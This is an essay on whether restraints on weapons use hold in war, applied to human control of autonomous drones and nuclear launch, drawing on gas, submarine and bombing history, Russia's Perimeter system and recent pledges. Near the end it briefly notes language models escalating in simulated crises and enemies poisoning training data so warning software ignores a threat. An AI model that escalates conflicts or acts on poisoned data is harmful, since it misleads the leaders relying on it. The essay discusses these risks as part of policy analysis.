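### Who followed the first violator?

| Breach | Who followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| German gas at Ypres, April 1915 | Britain | 5 months |
| German submarine attacks on merchant ships, from autumn 1939 | Britain, in the Skagerrak | Several months |
| German bombs on London, August 1940 | Britain, then Germany on a far larger scale | 1 day |
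| Italian gas in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No European power | – |
| Syrian gas attacks, from about 2013 | No major military power | – |
| Baltic states' exit from the mine treaty, December 2025 | Finland and Poland | 8 weeks |

States that suffered a breach quickly replied in kind if they could. Distant powers mostly did not follow, however shocking the breach. Finland and Poland are a partial exception because nobody had attacked them, but they thought they might be next. All five countries had announced their plans earlier in 2025. So if Russia removes human control of its weapons in its war with Ukraine, Ukraine is the state most likely to copy it, followed by Russia's other neighbours. The record gives less reason to expect China to change its policy because of a breach in Europe.

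The table omits the American submarine campaign because it was not really imitation. The United States had decided for itself that following the rule was too great a disadvantage, and other states could decide the same about human control without an example to follow.

### Explanations for restraint

Scharre and Lamberth explain the record with two sets of conditions. States must want the restraint, which depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with how useful it is. They must also be able to keep it, which takes a clear rule, a practical way to comply in battle, a way to see what others do, and preferably few states whose agreement matters. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and Sean Watts, whose work they build on, think a weapon's effectiveness is probably the most important factor. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little or no difference.

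This account explains the contrast between gas and bombing quite well. By 1939 governments knew that gas would add misery without deciding battles, and that the enemy would retaliate with gas. The economist Thomas Schelling added that "no gas" is a limit two enemies can settle on without talking to each other, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. Leaders could also keep gas locked in depots under central control. Bombers were already flying every night, and their crews had to tell a factory from the houses next to it in the dark. An autonomous mode that a drone crew can switch on is more like the bombers than the stored gas, because the crew already has it at hand.

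Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that each armed service has its own idea of the right way to fight, and that these ideas predict restraint in the Second World War better than the strength of the international rules. Britain's air force had prepared for long-range bombing, while Germany's had prepared mainly to support its army. In the air war between them, Britain was the first to attack targets on land. Officers on both sides disliked gas and had few plans for using it. Legro's theory fits the American submarine captains less well, because they had trained under one set of expectations and fought under another. He could reply that the beliefs of the planners in Washington mattered more. If he is right, the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is more worrying than a vague phrase in a directive.

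A third group of scholars emphasises taboos. Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) argues that gas came to seem worse than high explosive through decades of condemnation, not because it inherently is, and that avoiding it became a mark of a civilised state. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argues that American leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, against an enemy that had none, partly because they believed it would be wrong. Sceptics answer that nuclear weapons had few good targets there and that using them might have drawn in China or the Soviet Union. Survey experiments in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Press, Sagan and Valentino, found Americans much more willing to approve a nuclear strike when it would work better than a conventional one. A taboo may therefore be weakest when a state has most to gain by breaking it.

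### How a norm wears away

Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, describe how states can undermine a norm without openly rejecting it. They may endorse it and change nothing, interpret it so broadly that it permits what they already do, or break it and insist that they have honoured its values. Germany made arguments of this kind about canisters and undefended cities. China's five-part definition of the weapons it would ban leaves room for similar arguments. In *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), Panke and Petersohn stress that if nobody punishes a violator, others learn that they can break the norm too.

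A norm can also survive while its meaning changes. *Most humane of all weapons* argues that American air officers between the world wars talked about sparing civilians to justify the precision bombing they already wanted to do. This strengthened the norm, but people came to judge an attack by how carefully the crew had aimed rather than by how many civilians it killed. The norm of human control could change in a similar way if governments insist on human approval but stop asking whether it prevents mistakes.

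### How human control compares

The table scores human control on the features that seem to have helped earlier restraints.

| Feature that helps a restraint last | Score for human control | What scholars could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| States gain little by breaking it | Poor under heavy jamming, better among civilians | How much of the gain terminal guidance already provides |
| The forbidden act seems horrible | Mixed | Whether being killed by a machine's choice is worse than being killed by a soldier's |
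| The line is clear | Poor for "appropriate judgment", fair for a ban on machines that select people | Whether states can agree on what "select" means |
| Forces can comply in battle | Poor once links fail | Whether cables and better links will solve this |
| Few states matter | Poor, since the parts are cheap | Whether agreement among three or four major powers would be enough |
| Others can see a breach | Poor | How often wreckage or sealed records would reveal one |
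| Violators fear reprisal | Good between well-armed rivals, poor against weak enemies | Whether anyone would see a reprisal in kind as a punishment |

By 1939, the restraint on gas scored well on nearly every factor in the table, while human control scores well on none without a qualification. The overall comparison depends on how much weight each factor gets. Crootof, Watts, and Scharre and Lamberth would start with military value, which varies from mission to mission. Price would probably give more weight to horror, since a campaign can create it. Someone who follows Legro might ignore most of the table and look at what young officers learn.

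In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, such as verification, entry barriers and the availability of substitutes, and finds AI harder to restrain on all of them. But he is writing about AI development as a whole, and his finding may not apply to a rule that a person must choose the target. That rule is much narrower, and militaries can partly replace what it forbids with terminal guidance, in which a weapon steers itself to a target a person has chosen.

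### How much the cases can prove

There are fewer than ten good cases and at least seven features that might explain them, so several theories fit the record about equally well. The features are also easier to judge in hindsight. Historians can say that gas had little military value, but in 1915 generals hoped it might break the stalemate. In 1899 most experts expected submarines to be useful mainly for defending coasts, and delegates voted down a Russian proposal to ban them. Nobody in 2026 knows whether autonomous weapons will disappoint their users as gas did or surprise nearly everyone as submarines did.

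Sceptics also suspect that lasting bans cover only weapons nobody wanted. Blinding lasers fit that description, but gas fits it less well. Even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers into masks, in which they see less, tire sooner and shoot worse, so states that renounced it gave up something of value. Japan gave up far more when its rulers let firearms fall out of use for about 250 years from the early 1600s, although its armies had carried tens of thousands of guns into Korea in 1592. Japan could do this because it was at peace at home and had no dangerous neighbours. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannons were over 200 years old. So states can forgo a valuable weapon, but they have done so under conditions very different from those in Ukraine and Russia.

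The most serious difficulty is that human control restricts how weapons are used rather than banning one, and the two rules of that kind in this record, on submarines and on bombing, both collapsed in wartime. The submarine rule is the closer match. It required captains to pause before an attack, and the pause took away the advantage that made the weapon worth having. The enemy could also make compliance more dangerous, as Britain did by arming merchant ships and as a force with jammers does by cutting the link to an operator. Violations of human control are also harder to detect, because survivors of a drone strike can't tell whether anyone approved it, whereas survivors of a submarine attack could report that it came without warning.

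A rule requiring human control has two advantages over the submarine protocol. Terminal guidance can let drone crews obey the rule and still fight effectively, while submarine crews had no equivalent. States can also still choose how to write the rule. A general duty to exercise control would repeat the submarine protocol's weakness, because drone crews would have to apply it under fire. The ban the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons designed to target people would be more like the laser protocol. It would draw a clearer line and forbid the act that people find most disturbing. It would also leave armies free to use autonomous drones against tanks and radars, where they have most reason to want them.

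## Is human control of nuclear launch more likely to last?

The submarine rule failed because obeying it took away the submarine's main advantage. A state loses very little by waiting for a person to decide on a nuclear launch, as long as it can still retaliate hours after an attack. Waiting becomes dangerous if an enemy might kill everyone who can give the order before they give it.

### Why a state might automate retaliation

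Nuclear deterrence works only if the enemy expects retaliation. An enemy may stop expecting it if a surprise attack could kill the leaders at once. It may also reason that surviving leaders would have no motive to retaliate, since killing millions of foreigners would not bring back their own dead. Thomas Schelling argued that a government can make a threat more credible by giving up the power to withdraw it. In a game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. A machine that retaliates by itself would similarly make the threat of retaliation more credible.

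The extra deterrence may be small, though. Suppose an enemy would gain 10 from an attack and lose 1,000 from retaliation. Even if the attack had a 95 per cent chance of preventing any retaliation, the expected loss would be 50, five times the gain. Only an enemy that felt almost certain of preventing retaliation, or expected to be attacked anyway, would go ahead.

Automation also adds the risk of a mistaken launch. If a mistaken launch would be about as disastrous as an enemy attack, automation makes a state safer only if it prevents more attacks than it causes mistaken launches. A state that puts the chance of attack at one in a thousand per year would need a machine that launches by mistake less than once in a thousand years, even if the machine deterred every attack. By the same rule as for drones, engineers would need about 3,000 years of faultless operation to show this. They could use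 simulations instead, but they have no data from a real nuclear war to base them on.

### Perimeter

The closest thing to such a machine is Perimeter, a Soviet system that a former commander of Russia's missile forces has described as improved and still working. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes it as a way of sending orders. It launches special missiles that transmit the launch command directly to individual silos, bypassing command posts that an attack may have destroyed. This is a more modest role than in popular accounts, which call the system the Dead Hand and often portray it as a computer that could destroy the United States by itself.

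In the Soviet procedure, Perimeter came at the end of a longer sequence:

1. In peacetime the nuclear forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the top leaders can issue a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order but does not launch anything.
3. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
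4. The leaders, if they are alive, decide whether to retaliate.
5. If a reserve command post confirms explosions and has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central post, it can issue the order.

It is unknown how much freedom the operators have at the last step. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a crisis after warning the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Perimeter, visited the deep concrete bunkers where a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to launch, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that the person in charge could have been a minister or a 25-year-old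 junior officer. So a human was in the loop, but had little information and nobody to consult.

Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to hurry, because leaders who trust that somebody will retaliate after their deaths can wait to see whether a doubtful alarm is real. But it could deter only an enemy that knew about it, and Yarynich thought it utterly stupid to keep it secret. Russia's present arrangements may also differ from the Soviet ones. Since 2020, its nuclear doctrine has mentioned a launch based on reliable data about incoming missiles, before any have exploded. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep attackers guessing and doubts that the basic procedure has changed.

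### An American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed going further in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that warning time was running out. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, a submarine's missile takes about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. Under their proposal, the president would approve a set of responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, choose one of them and order it. Perimeter can be used only after explosions, but this system would act on its own assessment of what was in the air.

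The proposal met immediate resistance. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, pointed out its eerie similarities to the Soviet system, and O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that the idea should not be revived. Lowther and McGiffin's own article contains part of the case against it. They concede that AI cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as it learned Go, and they list other remedies, including mobile missiles that could survive a first strike. They also say their main concern is shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the United States picks.

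A response chosen in advance also leaves no room for mercy or doubt. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they might have taken it for an accident. A programmer could write an exception for one missile, but would have to guess what every other kind of accident would look like.

### The false alarm of 1983

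On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported a missile launch from the United States and several more a few minutes later. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

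Petrov doubted the alarm because he thought a surprise attack unlikely and expected a real one to involve far more missiles. The satellite system had also entered service only nine months earlier, and false alarms were common. As an illustration, suppose that in calm times the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and that the system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. An alarm then has only a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real. The chance that an alarm is real therefore depends heavily on the political situation, which satellites don't measure.

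The launch procedure protected the world at least as much as Petrov did, so the usual story that he prevented a nuclear war goes too far. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and Podvig thinks that officers there would probably have recognised it as false without him. If they hadn't, the most serious step open to the leaders was the preliminary command, after which they would have waited for explosions, and none would have come. A machine that launched on warning would have lacked these safeguards.

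Other incidents fit this reading. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and staff at all but one recognised the mistake. People also caused false alarms. In 1978 a commander showing a radar site to a party official ran training data without telling his superiors, and the simulated Chinese attack was reported to the General Staff as real. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

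These cases show that people can use context to reject a false warning, but not that they always will, since nobody would be left to study a case in which they had failed. Soviet operators were also sceptical because their equipment was poor, and they might have doubted a more reliable system less. An officer in a worse crisis than that of 1983 could reason just as Petrov did and be wrong.

### Why submarines make waiting possible

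The Soviet Union could wait because it expected some of its missiles to survive. Under the assumptions in one document that Podvig cites, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Missile submarines are more likely to survive because they are currently very hard to find. If a state has four at sea and an enemy has an independent 10 per cent chance of sinking each one in a surprise attack, the chance of losing all four is 1 in 10,000. The state can lose its silos and bomber bases, take a day to establish what happened, and still retaliate.

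Better tracking could change this. If the chance of sinking each submarine rose to 80 per cent, the enemy would sink all four 41 per cent of the time. The chances would probably not be independent, because a new method of finding one submarine would help find the rest. Software that combines faint signals from many sensors, or cheap underwater drones that follow a submarine out of port, might provide such a method, though the oceans are large and navies can adapt.

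Faster missiles are less of a threat than Lowther and McGiffin suggest, since a submarine is just as hard to find whether a missile takes six minutes or thirty to arrive. They are more of a threat to leaders and to the transmitters that pass on orders. A submarine that never receives an order is useless unless its crew has instructions for that case. In Britain, each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists. The letters solve the same problem as an automatic system, but a person still carries out the decision.

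Missile defence could also make speed matter again. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that the Pentagon's Emil Michael told senators in May 2026 that the planned Golden Dome shield has an "autonomous element". He hopes that an interceptor in space could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. A person could hardly approve each shot in that time. An interceptor fired in error would do far less harm than a nuclear missile. But if the shield worked well, China might doubt that missiles that survived an attack would get through, and so want to launch more of them sooner.

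### What governments have pledged

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The White House withdrew its 2024 version of this rule in June 2026. A December 2024 law still makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision, according to Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The law contains no outright ban.

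In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's official summary of the meeting included the same point. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted at the time, however, that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. India took a similar position at the UN in October 2026.

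The talks between Donald Trump and Xi in November 2026 produced a broader but vaguer understanding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A nuclear strike is a major operation, but a leader who switched on an automatic system might claim that this met the condition. The same week, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

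| Pledge or proposal | Decision to launch | Warning and advice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France, 2022 | Human control | Human control of "critical" actions | National policy |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control | Not covered | Joint affirmation |
| US law, 2024 | "Positive human actions" | AI allowed if it doesn't compromise safeguards | Statement of policy |
| UN resolution, 2025 | No autonomous decision | Human control and oversight of the whole system | Not binding |
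| US Senate committee's bill, 2026 | AI banned | AI for targeting not banned | Not passed |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | A human involved in major operations | Unclear | Spoken |

The nuclear powers' agreement on human control has limits. None of them voted for the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control over the entire system of nuclear command and communications. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits of AI in these systems. Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. These reasons suggest that governments want to use AI in most of what leads up to a launch, but they don't imply that any government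 wants machines to launch missiles.

The nuclear powers have since shown little interest in a wider discussion. All nine boycotted the conference where, on 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### AI in warning and advice

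US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, already relies on AI. In March 2026 its commander called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission because they help to interpret vast streams of data, according to Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The 2024 law permits AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to Encode, the campaign group that helped to draft it (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

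Suppose a president has six minutes to decide, and an officer reports that software puts the probability of an attack at 97 per cent and recommends one of three responses. The president agrees. This keeps the 2024 pledge because a human made the decision, but the software largely determined it. The president can't inspect the data or find out which assumption about the political situation produced the 97 per cent, so human control would be nominal in the decision where an error matters most.

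Mennesson and Harjani add that an enemy might corrupt the training data so that the software ignores a particular threat. An AI adviser could also be as ready to escalate as language models have been in simulated crises.

There is still a good case for some of this AI. Better software might not have mistaken sunlight for missiles in 1983, and software that analyses sensor data two minutes faster gives the president two more minutes to decide. The benefit depends on whether leaders use that time to think or their staffs plan for a faster response instead. AI that helps to reject false alarms also seems safer than AI that recommends a strike, because if it wrongly dismissed a real attack, submarines could still retaliate later. A pledge could allow the first use and ban the second, but no existing pledge does.

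### Interest, fear and norm

States keep human control of nuclear launch mainly out of self-interest. A mistaken launch could destroy the state that made it, so a government has reason to keep a human in the loop whatever its rivals do. States also have less reason to copy a rival's automation than they do with drones. If a rival automates its retaliation, the sensible response is to avoid triggering it, and a second automatic system would not help them do that. The United States has known about the Soviet Perimeter system for decades and has not built its own version.

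Fear of an accident gives states a reason to keep humans in control, but fear of a strike on its leadership led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. The state most likely to automate launch is therefore one with few weapons, no secure submarines and a stronger enemy that might try to kill its leaders. North Korea comes closest to this description. A law it passed in 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, though the law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would launch the strike.

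The norm is the weakest of the three supports. The explicit pledges about AI are only a few years old, and the older taboo on nuclear use concerns whether to use the weapons, not who decides. An official who opposes automation can cite the pledges, but they would probably not restrain a government that expected to be destroyed within ten minutes.

Human control of launch could thus survive its loss in conventional war, because the jamming and pilot shortages that favor automating conventional weapons are no reason to automate a nuclear decision. But conventional war may weaken the conditions that make it safe to wait before launching. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and autonomous vessels might one day follow missile submarines. An American commander has also praised AI's potential for integrating conventional and nuclear forces more closely, so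 staff who have learned to approve conventional targets in seconds might bring that habit to nuclear planning. An agreement between rivals to leave each other's submarines, warning radars and command links alone would do more to keep humans in control of launch than another declaration that humans are in control.
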